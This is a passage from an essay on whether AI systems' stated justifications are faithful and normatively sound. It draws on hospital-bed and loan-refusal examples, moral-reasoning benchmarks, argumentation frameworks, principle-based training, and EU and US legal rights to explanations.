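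A third account appeals to rules made by a legitimate authority. According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, an authority is normally legitimate when following its rules helps people act on the reasons they already have better than judging for themselves would. Its rules then replace those reasons in their decisions. Suppose a health authority has told doctors to rank patients by their chance of survival, ignore age, and toss a coin to break ties. If patients tie, the coin decides, and the system's reason fails even if extra years would otherwise have counted.

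| Account | Patients aged 30 and 70 | Patients aged 68 and 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, if expected years count | The younger | The younger, by a little |
| Facts, if each life counts equally | Coin toss | Coin toss |
| Principles no one could reasonably reject | Probably the younger | Probably a coin toss |
| Reasons citizens can share | Either policy | Either policy |
| The health authority's rule | Coin toss | Coin toss |

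People who agree that facts alone make reasons good can still disagree about the bed, so a developer who picks one of these accounts must still decide what her system should recommend. The appeal to authority has a weakness too. A bank could also have a rule that allows the use of postcodes, but that rule would justify a refusal only if the bank had the standing to make it.

### Measuring soundness without an agreed theory

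All this suggests that nobody can measure normative soundness. To score a justification, an evaluator has to decide which considerations are relevant and how much weight to give each. Moral theories give different answers, and there is no agreed way to choose between them, so her score would measure only how far the system shares her theory.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program that learned from a professional ethicist's judgments about cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. The ethicist rated how strongly each option affected four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and chose the option she thought was right. The program then looked for a rule that explained all her choices. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one ethicist would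 advise.

Replacing the ethicist with the public doesn't solve the problem. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with ratings from 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the average human ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. These differences are a good reason not to substitute the models for survey respondents, but they don't show whose judgments were better.

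Evaluators can find many faults without agreeing on a moral theory. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish between asking why an action is right overall and asking why some fact is a reason for it. For example, it may be right to donate to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying. A utilitarian would say their deaths are a reason because they are bad consequences, and a Kantian might appeal to their dignity, but both can accept the same justification for the donation. An evaluator can therefore object when a system ignores a danger to life, whichever theory is correct. She can also object if it relies on a false premise or treats two cases differently when there is no relevant difference between them.

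I think of these checks as filters.

These tests let an evaluator reject some justifications, but not choose among those that remain. Both "save the most years" and "toss a coin" would pass. So would a hospital's policy of consistently turning away patients of one religion, unless the evaluator also judged religion irrelevant. That is a moral judgment too, although far fewer people would dispute it than a judgment about age.

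### A pair of like cases

Suppose a tester gives the advisory system the same two patients twice and changes only the order in which the form lists them.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | The woman | The man |
| Ages and chances of survival | 30 and 70, both 60% | 30 and 70, both 60% |
| Waiting time | He has waited two hours longer | He has waited two hours longer |
| Recommendation | The woman | The man |
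| Stated reason | She has more years to gain | He has waited longer |

Each answer would look reasonable alone, and both stated reasons are true. But if two hours of waiting outweigh 40 years of age in one version, they must do so in the other too. The tester doesn't need to decide who should get the bed to conclude that at least one justification is unsound.

If the two patients had equal claims and the system picked one at random, its different recommendations would be acceptable, since Babic and colleagues allow that a random process can be justifiable in an emergency. But the honest justification would then have been "their claims are equal, so I chose at random", and the system instead gave a different justification each time.

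A system can also be too consistent. Suppose the tester lowers the woman's chance of survival from 60% to 5%. Her expected gain falls to 2.5 years (0.05 × 50), well below the man's 7.2, so "more years to gain" now favours the man. A system that still recommends the woman for that reason has ignored a change that matters by its own standard. A good test therefore needs some changes that should alter the answer and some that shouldn't.

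Language models are prone to the first kind of fault, partly because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, they can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Updates can also shift a model's judgments. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, so people with the same problem could get different advice depending on when they asked.

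*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers added irrelevant changes to cases and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features. The changes significantly affected how many features the models listed, but affected the moral content of the lists much less. This is compatible with the finding by Shaw and colleagues, because a model can list the same features both times and weigh them differently. In the hospital example, the system could list age and waiting time in both versions and still change its recommendation.

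### Benchmarks for moral reasoning

In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), they distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). A model's training data may include the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so the model could give good answers by imitation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem.

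Haas and colleagues recommend asking new questions that a model can't have seen, and changing both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. They also recommend varying the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Moral norms also vary between cultures and fields, and they don't think a clever test can solve this remaining problem. The roadmap proposes tests and doesn't provide scores for current models. One of its authors, the philosopher Joshua May, doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent.

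The most detailed benchmark so far is *MoReBench* (2025), which scores the reasoning instead of the verdict. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, some about advising a person and others about an AI system acting by itself. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 for each dilemma. They weighted each criterion from −3 (something a response should never do) to +3 (something critically important). A judge model then checked which criteria each response met.

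The researchers ran 14 reasoning models on half of the dilemmas and scored their chains of thought, or summaries of them where the developer kept the originals private.

| What the criteria cover | Share of all criteria | Criteria satisfied, average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 39% | 52.7% |
| Weighing them against each other logically | 24% | 47.9% |
| Helping the person to act | 16% | 50.1% |
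| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 13% | 53.6% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 8% | 81.1% |

These averages come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives lower figures for most rows, including 41.5% for weighing considerations. The high score for avoiding harm is less impressive than it looks, because a response that recommended nothing would probably score well too.

*MoReBench* offers some evidence that evaluators can measure soundness without agreeing on the verdict. For 30 dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test was small, but it suggests that the criteria don't favour one side. It also shows that good expert arguments of about 500 words score well below the maximum of 1, so a model's low score doesn't mean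 that it reasons worse than an expert.

The researchers also asked models to reason within five moral theories. The models satisfied about 65% of the criteria for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, but 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for a theory that derives morality from bargaining between self-interested people. A hospital that asked a model to apply a particular theory might therefore get better reasoning with some theories than with others.

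Zhu and Lazar argue that *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. They asked models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had. Lists by three leading models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the experts' points, compared with 68–72% for the same models' ordinary responses. They also had GPT-5.4 check whether the experts' criteria followed the benchmark's own instruction to describe what most good responses would include. After 44% of the criteria were rewritten to be more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

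The comparison is fairer to the models, but the new scores may be too generous because more general criteria are easier to meet. In the hospital bed case, many responses that meet "considers the effect on both families" would not meet "explains why the man's family might feel betrayed". Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the experts' points in its lists, and after the rewriting another small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4. Small models may reason this well about ethics, but it seems more likely that the revised test is so easy that it can't distinguish good reasoning from a thorough list. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing criteria and reaching a coherent judgment are different tasks, and that their results don't show whether models judge for the right reasons.

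Every dilemma in these tests also gives the model the main facts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises this practice and includes a test of whether a model recognises that it needs more information. The hospital's system would need this ability to ask about the woman's heart before recommending her.

### Ratings of moral advice

Asking people what they think of a model's moral advice is much easier. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* summarizes two such studies, published by Danica Dillion and colleagues in 2025. In one, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5 slightly above those of other people. In the other, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the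 *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

These ratings measure perceived soundness. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to an earlier experiment with similar results, attributes the models' advantage to style.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) reduced this problem by showing GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas that he had answered after the model's release, and included scholars and clergy among the raters. People who didn't know the source preferred GPT-4's advice in 57% of choices. The experts preferred it in 55.5%, but only 11 of them made such choices, so the result doesn't rule out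 a clear preference either way.

In their main experiment, 72.6% of people wanted a human adviser before they had seen any advice. Among those who saw both answers with the sources labelled, 53.2% preferred the human's. Reading the advice evidently made people more willing to accept it from an AI system. But participants were choosing the advice they found more useful, and a person can find advice useful even if it omits the consideration that should have decided the matter.

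### Argumentation frameworks

Developers can also try to build good reasons into a system. One method is an argumentation framework, which consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which others. Here is a small one for the hospital bed:

| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A: Give the bed to the woman, because she has more years to gain | Nothing |
| B: Hospital rules forbid doctors to consider age | A |
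| C: The hospital has suspended that rule during the emergency | B |

As a graph, this is C → B → A. A cautious way to evaluate it is to accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeat, ignoring attacks from rejected arguments. Nothing attacks C, so the system accepts C and rejects B. This removes A's only attacker, so the system accepts A too. If somebody adds argument D, that the suspension ended yesterday, the graph becomes D → C → B → A. The system now accepts D and B and rejects C and A. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which argument to challenge.

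The arguments that this procedure accepts form the grounded extension, which can be empty. Suppose the only arguments are "give her the bed, because she has more years to gain" and "give him the bed, because he has waited longer", and each attacks the other. The cautious procedure accepts neither. A more permissive rule uses preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that don't conflict and can counter every attack. There are two here, one for each patient, so the framework shows the moral disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

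*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) applies the method to a robot that helps an elderly patient. The robot can, for example, remind the patient to take medicine, warn that it will notify an overseer if the patient refuses, or go and recharge. A decision tree rates how far each action satisfies or violates seven duties, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy. The robot then ranks the actions using a principle that a program inferred from cases on which ethicists agreed. Liao and colleagues translate this knowledge into arguments so that the actions the framework accepts are the ones the robot would choose.

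The robot's justifications therefore come from the same knowledge as its decisions, as XPLAIN's did, which is a good reason to expect them to be faithful. Whether they are normatively sound depends on the ratings and the ethicists' cases. If the decision tree gives too little weight to a patient's right to refuse medicine, the framework will justify the wrong action without any logical error. If a language model first chose a patient and then drew a graph to support its choice, the graph would be an unfaithful rationalization, however clear it looked.

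### Training on written principles

Another method is to write principles in plain language and train a model to apply them. OpenAI introduced a version called deliberative alignment in 2024. A model receives a request with the relevant safety rules and writes a chain of thought that refers to them. A judge model selects good examples, and developers remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on these examples so that it learns to recall the rules. They then use reinforcement learning, with a judge model that is given the rules but not the chain of thought.

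Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly explains the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and why, and leaves Claude to weigh them in each case. This should work better than rules in situations that nobody foresaw when writing them. But broad values are also easier to cite in support of almost any decision. For example, "Care about everyone affected" could support giving the bed to either patient.

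A model trained in either way may cite a principle that had no effect on its answer. Frequent citation is weak evidence of an effect, because a model trained on examples that refer to the rules will learn to refer to them. A tester learns more from cases where the principle and a simpler habit lead to different answers.

Suppose two models both cite "save the most years of life" as their reason for recommending one patient over another. A tester gives each model 100 pairs of patients. In 60 pairs the younger patient has more expected years, and in the other 40 the younger patient is so ill that the older one has more. The first model always recommends the patient with more expected years, and the second always recommends the younger patient. Their recommendations and stated reasons are identical in the first 60 pairs. In the other 40, the second model cites the principle while recommending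 the patient with fewer expected years, so the principle can't be what guides it.

The first model's perfect record is good evidence that it uses expected years, but it might have learned this from medical texts rather than from the written principle. To find out, a developer could train two copies of the model on sets of documents that differ only in this principle, where one set tells the model to ignore age. If both copies recommend the same patients, the written principle made no difference to these decisions, whichever principle the models cite. Putting the two principles in the prompt would be easier, but it would show only that the model can follow a principle it has just read.

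Even a principle that shaped the model in training may not be the reason it acts on when it gives a particular answer. Training might have given it a habit of choosing younger patients, which it follows without considering the principle. The developer could then truthfully say that the principle explains the habit, but the man who didn't get the bed still wouldn't know whether anything had weighed his years against the woman's.

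## Reasons owed to the people a decision affects

The hospital could still offer the man a sound justification, with true reasons that favour giving the bed to the woman. He might reply that he asked why he lost the bed, and that reasons nobody weighed at the time don't explain that. Philosophers disagree about whether an institution owes people more than a sound justification. The law in Europe and the United States requires more for some decisions, including loan refusals.

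### Trust without explanation

Babic and colleagues think the justification is enough. Their argument has five premises:

1. To explain a decision is to give the operative reasons for it.
2. Nobody has access to the operative reasons of a complex AI model, even with programs such as LIME.
3. To justify a decision, it is enough to give normative reasons.
4. People can work out the normative reasons by moral argument, without looking inside the model.
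5. People can reasonably trust things they don't understand, such as paracetamol, if they have been well tested and trustworthy institutions stand behind them.

They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system even if nobody can explain it.

Premise 2 is too strong if it means that nobody can learn what drives a model's decisions. A bank can take 1,000 old applications, change only the postcode, and count how many decisions change. If 200 do, the postcode matters a great deal, and the bank has found this out without understanding any part of the network. (Finding no change would be weaker evidence, because the model might rely on something that stands in for the postcode, such as the applicant's school.)

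Premise 5 is easier to accept for drugs than for loans. Responding to a similar argument about medicine, Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that patients can accept a treatment nobody understands because trials measure how well it works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. These conditions often fail elsewhere. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he will be arrested again, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. A bank's interests differ from its applicants', and it sees whether the people it accepted repay their loans but not whether the people it refused would have. It is therefore much harder to show that a lending system is reliable than that paracetamol works.

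### One refusal and the whole system

Suppose 100 people from one postcode apply for loans, and a bank's system refuses them all because of where they live. Only 30 have debts above the bank's limit. By premise 3, the bank can justify refusing those 30, because they had no claim to a loan anyway, but not refusing the other 70 or using a system that does so.

A single refusal can also be unjustified even though the bank is right to use the system:

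| Case | Is the refusal justified? | Is the bank justified in using the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Her debt is over the limit, but the system refuses everyone from her postcode | Yes | No |
| Her debt is under the limit, but a clerk typed an extra zero into a fair and accurate system | No | Yes |

So a bank can't defend a particular refusal by saying that the system is right 95% of the time, and it can't defend the system by showing that one refusal was deserved. Babic and colleagues recognise both levels. They think the context determines whether a justification should rest on the process, the resulting distribution of benefits and harms, or both, and they too could object to the 70 refusals.

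Their argument is weaker when standards leave room for judgment. Suppose the bank has no fixed limit and weighs debt, savings and employment history together, so that many files would support either answer. The system approves these borderline applicants from most postcodes but refuses those from one. Each refused applicant gets a letter citing a real weakness in her file, which a reviewer would accept as a reason to refuse. But applicants from other postcodes with the same weakness got loans, so the weakness can't explain why she was refused and they weren't. Babic and colleagues accept that there is usually more than one way to justify a decision. The more outcomes a standard allows, the less a sound justification for one of them reveals about whether the choice was fair.

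### The judge who took a bribe

Babic and colleagues' best reply is their comparison with appeal courts. An American appeal court normally accepts the facts as the trial judge found them and looks for legal errors and unsound reasons in her decision. It doesn't ask whether she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor, and she may not know herself. If this is good enough when someone's liberty is at stake, it is hard to see why a bank's software should meet a higher standard.

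But Babic and colleagues admit an exception in a footnote. If the appeal court had evidence that the judge took a bribe, that would matter, presumably however well she had argued her decision. They treat this as an extreme case, but it shows that sound reasons are sometimes not enough even in their own example.

Other rules control judges' motives. Judges have to step aside from cases in which they have a personal interest, and taking a bribe is a crime. An appeal court can concentrate on a judge's stated reasons partly because these rules exist. A bank that wants its decisions judged on their stated reasons needs a similar safeguard, such as regular tests with pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. If its system passed good tests of this kind, a letter citing the applicant's debt would be much easier to accept, even if nobody could say exactly how the network reached its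 decision.

### Who answers for a stated reason

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) follow the philosopher Robert Brandom in treating assertion as an action. Someone who asserts that a house is on fire commits herself to defending the claim, acting on it, and taking the blame if she had no grounds for it. Most writers on AI ethics agree that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine can't assert anything either, so its output alone gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything.

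Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light meter, but the parrot hasn't told her so and can't defend the claim. A machine's output can serve as a justification only if a person vouches for it. People rarely notice this because a manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for the machine already. The person vouching need not understand how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched it over time and found it reliable. But if a claim turns out to be false, citing the machine's output is only an excuse for having made it.

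The argument applies to claims that people take on trust. Anyone who multiplies 83 by 97 has good reason to believe they are factors of 8,051, whoever or whatever supplied the numbers. The loan applicant can likewise check her debt ratio. But she can't check whether the debt was why the bank refused her, so she needs somebody to answer for that part of the letter.

The person who signs a decision may be unable to justify it. Sparrow and Flenady warn that institutions may hold people responsible for claims they could not have checked. An employee who signs 200 refusals a day and sees only the system's verdict is in this position.

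### Reasons for the person who signs

On a common view of moral responsibility, a person is to blame for an action only if she was in a position to know what she was doing. Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant deserves a loan, but the system recommends a refusal and gives no reason. The recommendation may be based on missed payments that the officer overlooked, or on the applicant's postcode. She can't tell which, so she has to guess whether to follow it. If she follows it and it was based on the postcode, she has helped to refuse someone because of where they live, but it would be unfair to blame her because she couldn't have known. The developers may not be to blame either, if they tested the system carefully and could not have foreseen the problem.

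This is an argument for giving the system's reasons to the officer before she decides. If the system cites a debt of 400% of income, she can check the file and find that the debt was entered with an extra zero. If it cites the postcode, she can overrule it if she thinks an applicant's postcode shouldn't count. If it cites missed payments that she had overlooked, she can change her mind.

The reasons are useful in this way only if they are the system's operative reasons, including the bad ones. A system that searched each file for the best available justification would cite the applicant's debt whenever it was high, and the officer would never learn that the postcode had affected the decision. Normative reasons may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a decision is acceptable, but someone whose job is to catch the system's mistakes needs the operative ones.

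### Better decisions and fairer procedures

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, distinguishes outcome-based arguments about explanation, which concern whether explanations lead to better decisions, from procedural arguments, according to which people are entitled to reasons even if the decisions stay the same.

Using an opaque system that is more accurate than a person may not reduce mistakes, although critics of explanation usually say it will. Buijsman replies that the system rarely makes the final decision, and that people often use its advice badly. In one experiment, people who judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time without help. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they were right only 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer 72% of the time when the system disagreed.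 Relying too much on a system can be just as harmful. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman accepts that the usual technical explanations, such as scores for the importance of each input, have made little or no difference in experiments. He thinks this is because they don't give people any real understanding of the system, and he cites a few studies in which explanations designed to make the output easier to check did reduce over-reliance. His other outcome-based argument is that someone who knows the reasoning behind a decision can point out what is wrong with it, and the institution can then avoid repeating the error.

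The procedural arguments don't depend on any of this. Kate Vredenburgh, whom Buijsman cites, argues that people need explanations to advocate for themselves, both by planning how to reach their goals under an institution's rules and by holding it to account for mistakes. The applicant who paid her debt down to 44% of her income and was refused again had planned around a reason that wasn't the real one, and she was wronged even if the bank's overall error rate is very low.

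Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems away from the final decision. He describes an insurer whose system automatically pays claims with a high enough score and sends the rest to an employee, who evaluates them without AI. An employee can therefore explain every rejection to the claimant.

A bank could do the same, but the postcode might still affect who gets a loan. Suppose the system automatically approves 80% of well-qualified applicants from most postcodes but only 40% of equally qualified applicants from one. An officer reviews the rest and refuses 30% of them, whatever their postcode. The overall refusal rate is 6% for most postcodes (0.2 × 0.3) and 18% for that one (0.6 × 0.3). The officer can give an honest reason for each refusal, and it is never the postcode, but living there triples an applicant's risk of refusal. The bank would still need to test the automatic step, which nobody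 explains.

### What those who hold power must explain

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Those who use it to govern must pursue justified ends, follow proper procedures, and have the right to decide. Justifying the decision itself addresses only the ends. A dictator who always chose wisely could justify every decision, but people would still have good reason to overthrow him.

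He adds that members of the community must be able to find out whether those who govern them meet the procedural standard and have the right to decide. Otherwise the standards do no good. Suppose a town appoints 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. A stranger who orders someone to pick up litter may be a real constable, but nobody can tell, so the order has no more authority than one from anyone else.

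Lazar wants to know which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a small change in the data would reverse the result, and who made the choices that shaped it. None of this requires an account of how a neural network works. His example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of Australians notices saying they had been overpaid benefits. It averaged people's incomes over time. If someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, averaging over the year would make it look as if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight while on benefits. Anyone who learned of this rule could see what was wrong with it.

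Babic and colleagues also value justifications as a check on power, because a decision-maker who has to give a reason exposes it to scrutiny. But if a bank uses a postcode rule and cites only debt in its letters, the public can object to its debt limit but not to the postcode rule. Lazar similarly says that unjustified decisions may need explaining most of all.

In Lazar's view, institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the individuals they decide about. They must be able to explain a decision when asked, but they can do so privately to public representatives if publicity would let people game the system. A bank might therefore meet this duty by opening its system to a regulator, without ever writing to the applicant. It is also debatable whether an ordinary bank governs anyone. A company whose scores most lenders use comes closer, because an applicant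 with a low score has few other places to borrow.

### Justifications written for the people affected

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) define a justification as an account of the goals and values that guide an institution's use of a system. They argue that the people affected want this information because they see the system as acting on the institution's intentions, and that it helps them decide whether to accept or contest a decision. When institutions have to publish their goals, others can also hold them to those goals.

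They distinguish local justifications, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern the whole system. Either kind should state values as well as technical facts, include opposing views, invite challenge, and suit the person who receives it. They sketch two examples for a system that was meant to rate unemployed Austrians' job prospects but never went into use. One gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm jobseekers, and the other lists the principles that the employment agency said guided the system's development.

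An agency can announce that it treats people equally and still use a system that doesn't, so Kolářová and Schmude suggest a further sheet on whether the system meets the agency's stated principles. They say a good explanation needs both the institution's goals and a record showing that it followed them. If a bank claims to ignore race and a refusal looks racially biased, the applicant should have a simple way to trigger a review.

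Their position paper doesn't test whether such documents help. They cite an experiment with a food donation service in which letting people help set the priorities made them more willing to accept decisions that favoured others. That is encouraging if the priorities were fair, but people also accept unsound decisions that come with persuasive reasons. Babic and colleagues say that if the best argument for giving justifications in some setting is that they placate people, it may be better to reconsider giving them there.

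### Legal rights to reasons

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the article can apply to someone refused credit.

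It is less clear whether she can use the right yet. The Act's main rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the obligations for systems like the bank's to December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and other parts of the Act have largely kept the original date, including the transparency duties in Article 50 (Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement*). On that reading, Article 86 already applies. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a bank might reply that no system counts as high-risk until 2 December 2027.

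Lucie has an older right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment said she couldn't afford it. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that the woman was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, so Lucie's bank could not comply by showing her its whole network. It might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

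In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific, principal reasons. The official commentary says these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Of the four letters the bank might have sent, only the one that names the postcode would comply. The one about a confidential score is too vague, and the other two cite factors that didn't decide the case. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, said in guidance that lenders must meet this duty even if their algorithms are too complex to explain. The duty comes from the act and the regulation, so it applies whether or not the guidance is still in force.

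| Rule | What the applicant can demand | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Mainly faithfulness about the procedure |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand | Faithfulness, and some help with checking |
| US Regulation B | The specific, principal reasons for the refusal | Faithfulness, and some help with checking |

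All three rules require more than Babic and colleagues do, because a sound reason that played no part in the decision would not satisfy them, but none requires the reason to be a good one. Under the American commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can simply give "length of residence" as the reason, much as the Digitalis Therapy Advisor could list high calcium without explaining why it mattered. Other rules determine whether a lender may use a factor at all. The ban on racial discrimination in lending, for example, might apply if the postcode stood in for race. An applicant who has been told that her postcode counted against her at least knows what to challenge.
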